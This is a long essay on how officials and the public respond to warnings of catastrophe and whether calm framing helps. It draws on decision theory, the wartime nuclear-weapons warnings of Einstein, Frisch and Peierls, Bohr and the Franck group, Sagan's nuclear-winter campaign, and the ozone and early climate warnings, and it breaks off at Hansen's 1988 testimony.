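# How the public and officials respond to warnings of catastrophe, and whether sober framing helps

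## What it means for a warning to be heeded, and what sober framing is

A calm presentation could make people more or less likely to believe experts who warn of a catastrophe. Scientists, engineers and intelligence analysts have had to choose how calmly to warn about nuclear weapons, the ozone layer, asteroids, volcanoes, epidemics and, more recently, artificial intelligence. The usual argument for calm is that officials distrust excitement and that a measured speaker sounds competent. The argument against it is that listeners judge a danger by the speaker's tone, so describing a mortal danger calmly may leave them thinking it is minor. Both arguments are plausible, but testing either requires first defining what counts as a response and what counts as calm.

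A warning is a claim, addressed to people who could act, that serious harm is coming unless they do something. Meyer and Otto (2016), in *How to warn*, distinguish warnings from signs and indications. On that view, a cracked wall is only a sign until somebody tells the owner what it means. Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy*, write that a warning can contain knowledge claims, relevance claims and action claims, which are roughly claims about what is going to happen, why it matters to the person addressed, and what that person should do.

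### Noticed, believed, acted on

People heed a warning when they notice it, believe it and act on it, and a warning can fail at any of these stages. In *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts* (2019), Meyer and colleagues ask why recipients accept some warnings while others are "ignored, disbelieved or simply not acted upon". The remedy depends on the stage. If officials didn't read a memo, it needs a better channel. If they didn't believe it, it needs stronger evidence or a more trusted messenger. If they believed it but didn't fund what it proposed, it may need a cheaper proposal, and changing its tone will probably do little.

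Researchers who study particular audiences divide the process into more specific steps. *The social psychology of public response to warnings* (Mileti and Peek, 2000) reviews how residents respond to emergencies and gives six steps: people hear the warning, understand it, believe it, apply it to themselves, decide what to do, and do it. Understanding can be difficult, since one listener takes a 50% probability as near certainty and another as rather unlikely. West, in *Best In Brief*, summarises an article by Michael Watkins and Max Bazerman that names three steps for organisations: recognition, prioritisation and mobilisation. Prioritisation, which has no counterpart in the list for residents, matters because a ministry can accept that a danger is real and still rank it below others.

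The stages of noticing a warning and acting on it can be hard to separate in practice. In the Harvard Gazette's *Missed opportunities* (2014), Bazerman recalls being pressed to alter his testimony while serving as an expert in a court case. He realized only weeks later, when he read that another expert had faced the same pressure, that this might be witness tampering and that he should have acted decisively. Asked whether he had failed to notice or had noticed and failed to act, he places the answer somewhere in the middle.

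Some experts also aim only for the early stages. Meyer (2020), in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, reports that many, including the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse, are content to be "heard and understood" and do not press for action. By that standard, a warning can succeed even if the harm still occurs. This is one reason Meyer and colleagues want to measure impact more finely than by whether effective prevention followed.

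### The four outcomes and the official's arithmetic

Whether people acted on a warning is a separate question from whether acting was a good idea. Here, a warning is true if the harm would have come without precautions, and false if it would not. C is the cost of the precaution, and L is the loss it would avert. People can act or not act on either kind of warning, so there are four outcomes.

| | Officials act | Officials do not act |
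|---|---|---|
| **Warning true** | Harm averted. Cost C. Nobody sees a disaster. | Missed warning. Loss L. Everyone sees the disaster. |
| **Warning false** | False alarm. Cost C. Nobody sees a disaster. | Warning rightly set aside. No cost. Nobody sees a disaster. |

A precaution that prevents a disaster costs the same as one that was never needed, and the two look the same afterwards because no disaster happens in either case. This is known as the prevention paradox.

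Officials have to choose before they know whether the harm will come. Weather forecasters long ago worked out a rule for this choice, which Richardson derives in *Predictability and economic value*. Acting costs C whether or not the harm comes. Not acting costs L if the harm comes and nothing if it doesn't, so when the harm has probability q, not acting costs q × L on average. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when q × L exceeds C, or equivalently when q exceeds C/L.

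With C = 1 and L = 100, the threshold is 1%. Suppose an official receives a hundred separate warnings, each with a 2% chance of being true. Acting on all of them costs 100, and about 98 of the precautions will prove unneeded. Ignoring all of them leads to about two disasters and costs about 200. At any probability between 1% and 50%, taking the precaution costs less on average than ignoring the warning, but the precaution will probably turn out to have been unnecessary.

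Low thresholds are common in ordinary business. Richardson collects estimates of C/L for several activities: 0.03 for raisin drying, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. An orchard owner with a ratio of 0.02 should protect the crop against a one-in-fifty chance of damage.

The rule assumes that money can express everything at stake and that the decision-maker cares only about the long-run average. Neither assumption suits a catastrophe, after which there may be no long run. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, considers how the rule changes when the aim is to avoid very large losses. In his example, a damaging day comes about once in thirty, protection costs a tenth of the loss, and the forecasts are moderately good. Average losses are lowest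 when the system raises a false alarm on 8% of the harmless days, but the best rate for limiting losses in the worst months is 23%. Someone trying to avoid ruin should therefore accept far more false alarms than someone trying to minimise average losses.

Rarity, however, weakens the case for acting on a warning. An official should decide based on the probability of disaster after hearing the warning, and for a rare disaster that probability starts very low. If a disaster strikes in one year out of 10,000 and C/L is still 1%, then by Stephenson's condition, acting on the warnings beats ignoring all of them only if a warning is more than 101 times as likely before a real disaster as in a year without one. Few forecasters of extreme events can show that they discriminate this well. So an official who declines to act on a frightening claim from an unproven source may be reasoning correctly.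 Roulston and Smith (2004) add that if false alarms make people stop complying, the best threshold for issuing a warning can lie above C/L.

A single outcome is therefore a poor guide to who was right. An official who ignores every 2% warning will look sensible 98 times in a hundred, but at twice the cost. A scientist who put the chance of harm at 2% and then saw nothing happen got the result she thought most likely, so she hasn't been refuted. But the same is true of someone who claimed a small risk carelessly, and Richardson mentions the complaint that probability forecasts are never wrong. Such forecasts can be tested over a long record, because harm should follow about one in fifty claims of 2%. No such record exists for dangers that come once or not at all, so a fair judge has to consider what the person knew at the time and how well they reasoned from it.

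People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when they know what the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave participants accounts of medical decisions and monetary gambles, including their outcomes, and asked them to rate the thinking behind each decision. Participants rated the same decision higher when it had ended well, although they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had had, so the outcome should have made no difference. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication of the first experiment, increased the number of participants from 20 to 692 and found the same effect. Hindsight bias, the tendency to think a known outcome was easier to foresee than it was, leads people to judge officials who did not act before a disaster even more harshly.

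### Four things that "sober" runs together

Sober framing means describing a danger in calm, factual language, stating the uncertainty and proposing a proportionate action. Alarm framing uses language or images meant to arouse fear or urgency. In everyday use, though, "sober" refers at once to how severe the speaker says the danger is, how certain the speaker sounds, how emotional the language is, and what action the speaker asks for.

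Suppose an engineer writes to a town council: "Our survey found water seeping under the dam. We put the chance that it fails this winter at about 2%. A failure could kill 3,000 people in the lower town. We recommend lowering the reservoir by four metres until we repair the base." She can change any one of these four statements without changing the others.

| What she changes | The new wording |
|---|---|
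| Severity | "A failure would flood the playing fields and about twenty cellars." |
| Certainty | "The dam will fail this winter." |
| Emotion | "A failure could drown 3,000 of our neighbours, children among them, in the dark and in their beds." |
| Action | "We recommend moving the whole lower town to higher ground before winter." |

The original letter is sober in tone by any ordinary standard, although it mentions 3,000 deaths. A writer can warn calmly of an extreme danger or excitedly of a minor one, such as damage to cellars.

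A speaker can be unsure whether an event will happen but sure what people should do, and Mileti and Peek recommend saying both. In their sample wording, officials admit that they cannot know whether a reactor will explode, then tell everyone within two miles to leave now. This wording is sober without being hedged. The distinction matters because Meyer found many warnings about conflict too vague or hedged to be much use to their recipients.

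Three of the four components correspond to terms in the official's calculation. Severity bears on L, certainty on the probability, and the action requested on C. The fourth, emotional language, changes none of these terms. It can still matter by holding attention or by serving as evidence of what the speaker really believes, and a listener may take it as a sign of conviction or of poor judgement. The calculation can't determine which reading will prevail, so finding the effect of tone requires observation.

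A perfectly logical official would also judge whether a danger is real without considering the appeal of the remedy, but many people doubt a danger when they dislike the proposed remedy. *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (Duke Today, 2014) describes a study in which Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay called this "solution aversion." According to IFLScience, 22% of Republicans agreed that the world would warm as much as scientists expected when the proposed answer to climate change was taxation or government regulation, compared with 55% when it was new technology promoted through the free market. About two thirds of the Republicans kept the same view under either remedy, so the effect has limits. But it is large enough to mislead anyone studying tone, because listeners who seem to reject a warning for its shrillness may be rejecting the remedy.

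People who warn about AI disagree over tone. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wants discussion that is "sober, fact-based". In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) urges colleagues to say outright that they fear extinction. They are partly talking about different things, since Amodei objects to off-putting language and to extreme demands without the evidence to justify them, and Soares says in a footnote that he wants courage in the content, not the tone.

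### The public and officials as audiences

A household that hears a warning has to decide what to do with its own time, money and safety. In *The Protective Action Decision Model*, Lindell and Perry (2012) explain that people must first receive the message, pay attention to it and understand its words. They then weigh the threat, the protective actions open to them, and the authorities and others involved. They judge the threat by how it could affect them personally, through death or injury, damage to the house, or disruption of work, school and shopping. Panic is rare, and Lindell and Perry trace bad responses more often to inadequate information than to faulty thinking. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for example, Mileti and Peek report that more than ten times as many people left as the authorities had advised to leave, and that 83% of those who left gave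 confusing and conflicting information as a reason.

An official is usually in no personal danger and is spending other people's money. Meyer points out that experts see few warnings in their own field and so underestimate how many reach a senior official, typically with a request for funds. Officials learn to look for what the person giving a warning stands to gain. One of the most successful conflict warnings in his team's research described the humanitarian suffering, but also how evangelical Christians at home would react to the crisis and how it might affect the decision-makers' electoral chances. He also found that asking for something politically impossible can damage the speaker's credibility, though he thinks experts sometimes have to ask for it anyway, to widen what officials will consider.

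An official who orders a precaution risks immediate public blame for it, while the loss it guards against may fall on a successor or never come. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American disaster spending with election returns. It found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparedness, even though it estimated that a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 of later damage. Later work disputes how far voters are at fault. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, argues that legislators underestimate the public's interest in preparation. If so, part of the incentive to wait comes from a mistaken belief about voters, which legislators could correct.

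Blame also affects how the public hears officials. The University of Bath's *Do Warnings Work?* observes that issuing a warning moves some of the responsibility onto the people who receive it, and that they may suspect the agency of protecting itself from blame. The same wording may therefore work on the public but fail with officials, or the reverse. Vivid detail about rising water, for example, could help a family picture its own street but strike a finance minister as lobbying.

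### What each kind of evidence can show

Case histories can establish who received a warning, when, how they interpreted it and at which stage it stopped, but not what a different wording would have done. For example, Soares had advised the drafters of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, to speak openly of extinction. The legislature weakened the bill and the governor vetoed it. One of the drafters concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that it had been too timid for anyone to believe the danger behind it, but he concedes that the episode doesn't show which of them was right. Comparing two similar dangers helps, but they will usually differ in cost and politics as well as in the tone of the warnings.

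Coded comparisons score many warnings on the same features and look for features that correlate with a response. They can correct impressions left by famous cases. King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019) recounts that Meyer began by doubting that good early warnings were as common as press coverage of disasters implied. His team studied cases from Rwanda in 1994 to Crimea in 2014 and found that the literature did tend to overestimate how many there were. But a correlation across cases does not isolate the effect of tone, and it also depends on how researchers choose the cases. If the people who warn calmly also tend to be the ones officials already trust, the effect of trust will look like an effect of calm.

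Experiments deal with that problem by assigning wordings at random. A researcher could send the five versions of the dam letter to five randomly chosen groups and attribute any difference in belief to the one component that changed. But experiments mostly measure what volunteers say they believe or would do a few minutes after reading about a danger that does not threaten them, and hardly any of the volunteers are officials with a budget to defend. We therefore learn more from experiments about belief than about action, and more about the public than about officials.

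## Physicists' warnings about nuclear weapons, 1939 to 1945 and 1983

Between 1939 and 1945, physicists who largely knew one another and worked from the same science sent governments four well-documented warnings about nuclear weapons. Governments acted on two and set the other two aside. In 1983 a group of atmospheric scientists gave a fifth warning, about the climate after a nuclear war, and took it to the public before it appeared in a scientific journal.

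### Einstein, Frisch and Peierls

In *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt*, Einstein (1939) told the president that a chain reaction in uranium might make a new weapon possible. He prepared the letter with the physicist Leo Szilard and with Alexander Sachs, an economist who had advised Roosevelt. Einstein dated it 2 August, but the outbreak of war delayed its delivery until 11 October, when Sachs handed it over.

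The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* reproduces Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, which is heavily hedged. Einstein was almost certain that physicists would soon achieve a chain reaction, but thought it only "conceivable—though much less certain" that bombs would follow. He wrote that one bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port, but might be too heavy for an aircraft. He made the modest suggestion that Roosevelt ask someone he trusted, perhaps unofficially, to keep departments informed, look after the supply of uranium ore and find money for laboratories, partly from private donors. The letter ended with circumstantial evidence about Germany. The Germans had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines, and a senior official's son worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American experiments.

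Roosevelt acted on the letter at roughly the scale it proposed. He set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which made a first grant of $6,000.

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees at the University of Birmingham, offered more definite information in March 1940. Physicists had mostly considered bombs of ordinary uranium, in which the common isotope, uranium-238, absorbs too many neutrons for a chain reaction. In *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, they considered a lump of the rare isotope, uranium-235. Each fission releases about 2.3 neutrons, and the lump explodes if enough of them hit another nucleus before escaping through the surface. They calculated that this happens once the radius exceeds 0.8 times the average distance a neutron travels between collisions, which they took to be 2.6 cm. That gives a radius of 2.1 cm and a mass of about 600 grams. In the part written for officials,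 they gave the mass as "about one pound".

The memorandum's figure for the critical size was far too low. According to a 1994 note in the published text, a neutron is about a third as likely to cause fission in uranium-235 as Frisch and Peierls had assumed, so neutrons travel about three times as far. This triples the critical radius and raises the critical mass, which grows with the cube of the radius, about 27 times. The memorandum was persuasive partly because this error made the bomb look much easier to build than it was. But Frisch and Peierls had identified the critical size as the main uncertainty. They explained that a larger value would make the bomb harder to build, and that separating a small amount of uranium-235 would settle the question. They asked for immediate steps to separate at least that much.

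In a 1940 memorandum, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls warned bluntly that the blast from a uranium bomb would probably destroy the centre of a big city, that radioactivity might kill people several miles downwind, and that no shelter would protect people on a large scale. They thought Germany might already be working on such a weapon and that the best reply would be to have one too. But they also said Britain might not want to use it, because it would kill so many civilians.

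The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* traces the document from the physicist Mark Oliphant to Sir Henry Tizard, who headed the government's committee on the science of air warfare. Tizard asked George Thomson to convene what became the MAUD Committee. As refugees, Frisch and Peierls could not sit on it, but Thomson arranged for them to serve as consultants. The committee's 1941 report strongly influenced the American programme, but only with Oliphant's help. When he visited the United States that summer, he found that Lyman Briggs, the chairman of Roosevelt's uranium committee, had put the British papers in his safe, so Oliphant went to see the leading American physicists himself.

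The two warnings that governments acted on both rested on fear of a German bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, the German programme never came remotely close to building one, so the warnings were false alarms on that point, although the physicists were right that a bomb was possible. Einstein later said that he would not have lifted a finger had he known the Germans would fail. But he could not have known this in 1939, and a small research grant was a cheap precaution against even a slight chance that Hitler alone would have such a weapon.

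### Bohr's meetings with Churchill and Roosevelt

Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and learned in London how far the Allied bomb project had advanced. Aaserud (2006), in *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'*, writes that Bohr then proposed that Britain and the United States tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, so that negotiations on international control could follow the war. He expected distrust and an arms race if they kept the bomb secret from their ally.

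Bohr had extraordinary access to people in power. Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for the British side of the project, supported him in private. Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice close to Roosevelt, took Bohr's ideas to the president and reported that he was interested. In London, Sir Henry Dale, the President of the Royal Society, helped arrange a meeting with Winston Churchill but feared that the desperately preoccupied prime minister would not be able to follow Bohr's "inarticulate whisper". Bohr and Churchill met on 16 May 1944, three weeks before D-Day. Churchill hardly let Bohr explain himself and talked about other matters with Lord Cherwell, his scientific adviser. Farmelo's *Churchill's Bomb* quotes Bohr's account of the meeting: "He scolded us like two schoolboys".

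Six days later Bohr tried again in writing. In *Bohr Letter to Churchill*, Bohr (1944) praised the laboratories, compared the physicists with alchemists and assured Churchill that the responsibility lay "with the statesmen alone". He raised the danger of an arms race in a single sentence, about how "an eventual competition" might perhaps influence the statesmen's judgement, and it was so indirect that a busy reader could have missed the warning. He did not mention the Soviet Union or ask for anything in particular.

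The memorandum Bohr wrote for Roosevelt in July was clearer about the harm. In extracts later published in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950), he argued that without an agreement on control, "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage. He remained vague about what to do. He recommended an "early initiative" and suggested that scientists of different nations might help make preliminary contact, but the extracts never mention the Soviet Union. Roosevelt met him on 26 August, expressed strong appreciation of his ideas and promised to take them up with Churchill.

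By 19 September, Roosevelt and Churchill (1944) had agreed in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* to reject "the suggestion that the world should be informed" and to order enquiries into Bohr to ensure that he leaked nothing to the Russians. Churchill told Cherwell that Bohr ought to be confined, or at least made to see how close he was to "mortal crimes". Aaserud traces the suspicion to Bohr's conversation with Frankfurter, who lacked formal clearance, and above all to a letter from the Soviet physicist Peter Kapitza inviting Bohr to Moscow. Bohr had declined in a reply written with the help of the British Secret Service.

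The leaders had also rejected something Bohr had not proposed. Meade (2023), in *J. Robert Oppenheimer*, reproduces a 1964 talk in which Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, attributed the outcome to "a substantial if not total misunderstanding". Bohr wanted someone with Roosevelt's authority to talk to Stalin, and did not want to tell the world anything yet. A record from the time supports Oppenheimer. In *Bush's Memo of Conference*, Vannevar Bush (1944), who directed American wartime science, described a White House meeting on 22 September at which Roosevelt asked whether Bohr was trusted. Bush understood Bohr's ideas to include using the bomb as a threat against Germany and keeping it under British and American control after the war. The second is nearly the opposite of what Bohr wanted.

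Bohr was therefore partly responsible for the failure, because he wrote too obscurely for his readers to know what he was asking them to do. But he would probably have failed with Churchill even if he had been clearer. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Churchill and the Bomb*, Churchill had been writing popular articles about nuclear weapons since the 1920s and had doubted in 1931 whether politicians could handle such power. He already knew that the bomb would be dangerous. He wanted Britain to share it with the United States, and in 1943 he had signed a secret agreement with Roosevelt to secure that.

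### The Franck Report

In June 1945, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, argued in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) that the United States could keep its lead in nuclear weapons for only a few years. They warned that a surprise attack on Japan with the bomb would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement to control such weapons. They proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island, so that America could tell the world it had such a weapon and had chosen not to use it.

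Much of the report is careful strategic reasoning. The scientists estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level. They also argued, on grounds of national interest alone, that even readers who thought an agreement hopeless should want to delay revealing the bomb, because revealing it would start the race before the United States had built up a large stockpile.

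The tone was not always calm. The scientists wrote of living with a vision of the "Pearl Harbor disaster, repeated in thousandfold magnification", in every major American city, and concluded that without international control the only protection would be to disperse cities and industry. Officials inked out parts of the text, and one changed a description of the bomb from a million times more destructive than a rocket bomb to a thousand times.

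The report also came late. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), the Interim Committee, which advised the government on the bomb, had already concluded on 1 June that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Franck's group formed only after Arthur Compton brought that news to Chicago. La Radioactivité's *The Scientists who opposed dropping atomic bombs on Japan* dates the report's arrival in Washington to 12 June. Four days later the committee's scientific panel, which included Compton and Oppenheimer, said it could propose no technical demonstration likely to end the war. The report's recipients could therefore weigh the Franck group's judgement against that of equally eminent physicists.

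American officials knew of the wider danger when they made the decision. In *Memorandum discussed with the President*, Secretary of War Stimson (1945) told Harry Truman on 25 April that a single bomb could destroy a city, and that the United States would almost certainly not remain the only country able to build one. Oppenheimer recalled that Stimson and several of his advisers also saw international control and relations with Russia as the central problem. On 21 June the Interim Committee accepted the scientific panel's advice that the government should talk to its allies about the future before using the bomb. But at Potsdam, Truman merely remarked to Stalin that he had a powerful new weapon. Officials had believed this part of the warning and agreed to a version of the remedy, but the remedy still failed at the last stage.

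### Why governments acted on two of the four

| Warning | How it reached the government | First step requested | What the recipients already wanted | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein and Szilard, 1939 | An adviser gave it to the president | Appoint a contact; find ore and money | Not to fall behind Germany | Committee and $6,000 |
| Frisch and Peierls, 1940 | Two refugees, through a colleague and an official | Separate a small sample of uranium-235 | A weapon before Germany had one | MAUD Committee |
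| Bohr, 1944 | Meetings with both leaders | Approach the Soviet Union early | Secrecy and Anglo-American control | Rejection and enquiries into Bohr |
| Franck and colleagues, 1945 | Report to a government committee | Demonstrate the bomb | A quick end to the war with Japan | Use without warning |

Tone does little to explain which warnings succeeded. Bohr was the most restrained writer, and he failed completely. Frisch and Peierls described mass death more graphically, and their warning led to a committee. The Franck group used the most emotional language, but it was addressing people who had already made a decision. If anything, the comparison favours plain speech over soothing or frightening speech, since Frisch and Peierls stated clearly what they feared and what they wanted.

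Access to leaders explains even less. Bohr spoke to both Roosevelt and Churchill, while British rules kept Frisch and Peierls off the committee that their paper had prompted. Such access can also be a disadvantage. Frankfurter's involvement alarmed Roosevelt, who wanted to know how a judge had learned of the project. Reaching people who can assess a warning may matter more than reaching powerful people. Tizard could pass the Frisch-Peierls paper to people with the time and training to check it, whereas Churchill had to judge Bohr's argument on the spot.

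A concrete next step probably helped, but the Franck group offered one too. Its proposal was riskier and harder to reverse. Roosevelt could have ended the uranium research at any point, and the British government could have decided not to build a plant if its experiments had disappointed. Nobody could have taken back a demonstration of the bomb, or made Stalin forget what an envoy had told him. In the official's arithmetic, Einstein, Frisch and Peierls asked for a small C at first, although the American project eventually cost about $2 billion. Bohr and Franck asked governments at war to risk an advantage those governments believed they held.

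The remaining explanation, that officials accepted advice when it fit what they already wanted, matches all four outcomes. Churchill's agreement of 1943 and the Interim Committee's conclusion of 1 June are earlier evidence of what officials wanted, so the explanation doesn't rest only on what they later did. Still, four cases cannot separate this factor from timing or from how much officials would have had to give up. Following the unwelcome advice would also have meant giving up more, and Franck's advice arrived after the decision. Roosevelt is also hard to classify, because he seemed to welcome Bohr's ideas in August but rejected them in September, after talking to Churchill. He may have been polite the first time, or a trusted ally's distrust may have changed his mind.

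We also don't know whether acting on the later warnings would have prevented the arms race. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, within the period the Franck group had predicted, so Bohr and Franck were right about the danger. Oppenheimer admired Bohr's plan but saw nothing in Stalin's behaviour to give "any shred of hope" that it would have worked.

### Nuclear winter

Carl Sagan, an astronomer and the best-known scientist on American television, took his warning to the public first, whereas the physicists of the 1940s had written to officials in secret. On 30 October 1983 he described "nuclear winter" in *Parade*, a magazine that millions of Americans received with their Sunday newspapers. He wrote that smoke from cities set on fire in a nuclear war would block sunlight around the northern hemisphere and cool the land beneath. He told readers that in the main case he and his colleagues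 had modelled, a war of 5,000 megatons, temperatures away from the coasts fell to about minus 25 °C and stayed below freezing for months. A conference in Washington opened the next day.

The technical paper, by Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan, appeared in *Science* on 23 December, nearly eight weeks later. Critics complained that the campaign had come before the evidence. About a hundred scientists had examined the work at a closed meeting in April, but readers of *Parade* had no paper to check. The paper's claims were also more guarded than the headlines. The authors used a one-dimensional model, which represents the atmosphere as a single column of air over land and leaves out winds and the warmth of the oceans. They cautioned that real cooling might be about 30% smaller in the middle of continents and 70% smaller along coasts.

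In *Foreign Affairs* that winter, Sagan used the finding to argue for cutting the world's arsenals from tens of thousands of warheads to below the threshold for a climatic catastrophe, which he put very roughly at 500 to 2,000. Edward Teller, the physicist who championed the hydrogen bomb, replied in *Nature* in 1984 that using speculative theories of worldwide destruction to call for a particular policy damaged the reputation of science.

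The Reagan administration accepted much of the warning but used it to support policies it already favoured, not those Sagan wanted. Ronald Reagan mentioned nuclear winter in an interview with the *New York Times* in February 1985, comparing it with the "year without a summer" that followed a volcanic eruption in the nineteenth century. A month later the Defense Department told Congress that the effect was possible but very uncertain, and argued that the danger strengthened the case for deterrence and for Reagan's planned missile defence. In Moscow, Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov ran their own climate model and also found severe cooling. The Soviet government used the idea in its campaign against American weapons, which made it easier for Western critics to dismiss the whole subject as propaganda.

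In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, climate scientists at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, used a three-dimensional model with winds and a warm ocean and found much milder and shorter cooling. In *Foreign Affairs* they judged the most apocalyptic conclusions of the original hypothesis to be extremely improbable. People called the new picture "nuclear autumn", and many took it to mean that the danger had gone away. Thompson and Schneider disagreed, because a brief summer cold spell can ruin harvests, and they still expected the indirect effects of a war to threaten people far from the fighting. In 2007 Alan Robock, Luke Oman and Stenchikov used a newer model, in which smoke rose higher and stayed up for years, and again found catastrophic cooling after a large war.

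Sagan lost more credibility when a forecast he helped make proved wrong. In January 1991 he and several colleagues warned that if Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, smoke might reach the upper atmosphere and damage harvests across South Asia. Iraqi troops lit more than 600 wells. The smoke darkened the sky and cooled the Gulf region by several degrees, but little of it rose high enough to spread widely, and Asia escaped the predicted damage. Sagan later admitted the error in *The Demon-Haunted World*. The episode didn't test what smoke from hundreds of burning cities would do, but it gave reason to doubt his confidence in predicting how high smoke would rise, and nuclear winter also depends on that height.

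The publicity won the subject serious attention that the scientific paper alone would probably not have received. Within two years the United States National Academy of Sciences and an international group of several hundred scientists had both published assessments that took the danger seriously while stressing the uncertainty. But Sagan had fixed an extreme result in the public mind before other groups could test it, so when the estimates came down, a normal scientific correction looked like a retreat. How much of the hostility came from the publicity is less clear, because his opponents also disliked the remedy, deep cuts in nuclear weapons. Teller would probably not have welcomed those cuts even if Sagan had waited for *Science* to publish the paper.

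Historians and participants disagree about whether the nuclear winter warning changed policy. Lawrence Badash, in *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009), writes that the American administration absorbed the idea into its existing plans. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that the Soviet and American models had been a great stimulus to act, and Robock has cited this as evidence that nuclear winter research helped to end the arms race. Gorbachev was in a position to know, but he was speaking years later, and he had also had strong economic and political reasons for his decisions. Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), finds that scientists with contacts across the Cold War divide influenced Soviet arms policy. If the warning influenced Soviet policy, private conversations among people who trusted one another may have contributed as much as the article in *Parade*.

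## Ozone loss and climate change: similar science, different responses

Nine years before Sagan wrote about nuclear winter, two chemists warned of a danger to the ozone layer. Like his warning, theirs rested on calculations of harm that nobody had yet observed. Governments eventually removed most of the cause. Climate scientists' warnings about greenhouse gases have had far less success, although the two problems look alike. In both, gases released by many countries stay in the air for decades or longer, so the harm is hard to reverse and no country can prevent it alone.

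### A treaty before the cause was settled

Manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerator coolants because the alternatives were poisonous or flammable, and later used them mostly in spray cans. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Nature* that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere because almost nothing lower down destroys them. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which attacks ozone in two steps:

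Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) cites a 1971 estimate that a 1% ozone loss would cause 7,000 extra cases a year.

A senior executive at DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, told a Senate panel that the hypothesis was "purely speculative". Industry representatives argued that a year's delay would do no harm and that regulators should wait for more research. But American consumers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1977 Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate substances that might "reasonably be anticipated" to damage the stratosphere and endanger health. A year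 later the agency banned CFCs in nonessential sprays, and American production of CFCs for aerosols fell by nearly 95%. Congress and the EPA based these decisions on laboratory chemistry and models.

European governments mostly preferred voluntary codes. Britain earned foreign exchange by exporting CFCs, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the main producers. The scientific case also seemed to weaken for a while. As chemists revised their measurements of the reactions, the National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from about 16% in 1979 to between 2% and 4% in 1984. In 1982 some members of the American delegation to the international talks said they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned.

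The United States resumed its support for international controls in 1983, but it asked other countries only for the aerosol ban it had already imposed on itself. In 1985 American officials emphasised a new theory that ozone levels might suddenly collapse, and European leaders accused them of "scare-mongering".

On 22 March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, promising to cooperate on research and exchange information. They set no limits on CFCs, but agreed to keep negotiating a protocol that might, with a target date of 1987.

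Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published their measurements in *Nature* eight weeks later. Ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about 40% in the Antarctic spring. They suspected chlorine, but the standard models had not predicted so large a loss, and other scientists proposed that changing winds or the solar cycle had caused it. The cause was still uncertain when governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, agreeing to cut CFCs by half by 1998. Two weeks later, scientists who had flown instruments into the ozone hole from southern Chile announced that chlorine compounds were abundant where ozone was missing. In 1988, the International Ozone Trends Panel confirmed that CFCs were the main cause.

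The American aerosol ban and the Vienna Convention came before anyone outside a small group knew of the Antarctic ozone hole, and the first binding cuts came before anyone had established its cause. When governments agreed to those cuts, a detailed 1986 assessment had already concluded that continued growth in CFCs would produce large ozone losses worldwide, whatever was happening over Antarctica. Once scientists had established the cause, stronger action became easier, and in London in 1990 governments agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000.

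### Hansen's testimony and the way to Kyoto

James Hansen, director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, testified to a Senate committee on 23 June 1988, during a severe drought and with the temperature in Washington above 38 °C. In his published statement (Hansen, 1988, in *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*), he concluded that the earth was warmer than at any time in the history of instrumental measurements, that he could attribute the warming to the greenhouse effect with "a high degree of confidence", and that his model showed the effect was already large enough to make summer heat waves more likely.

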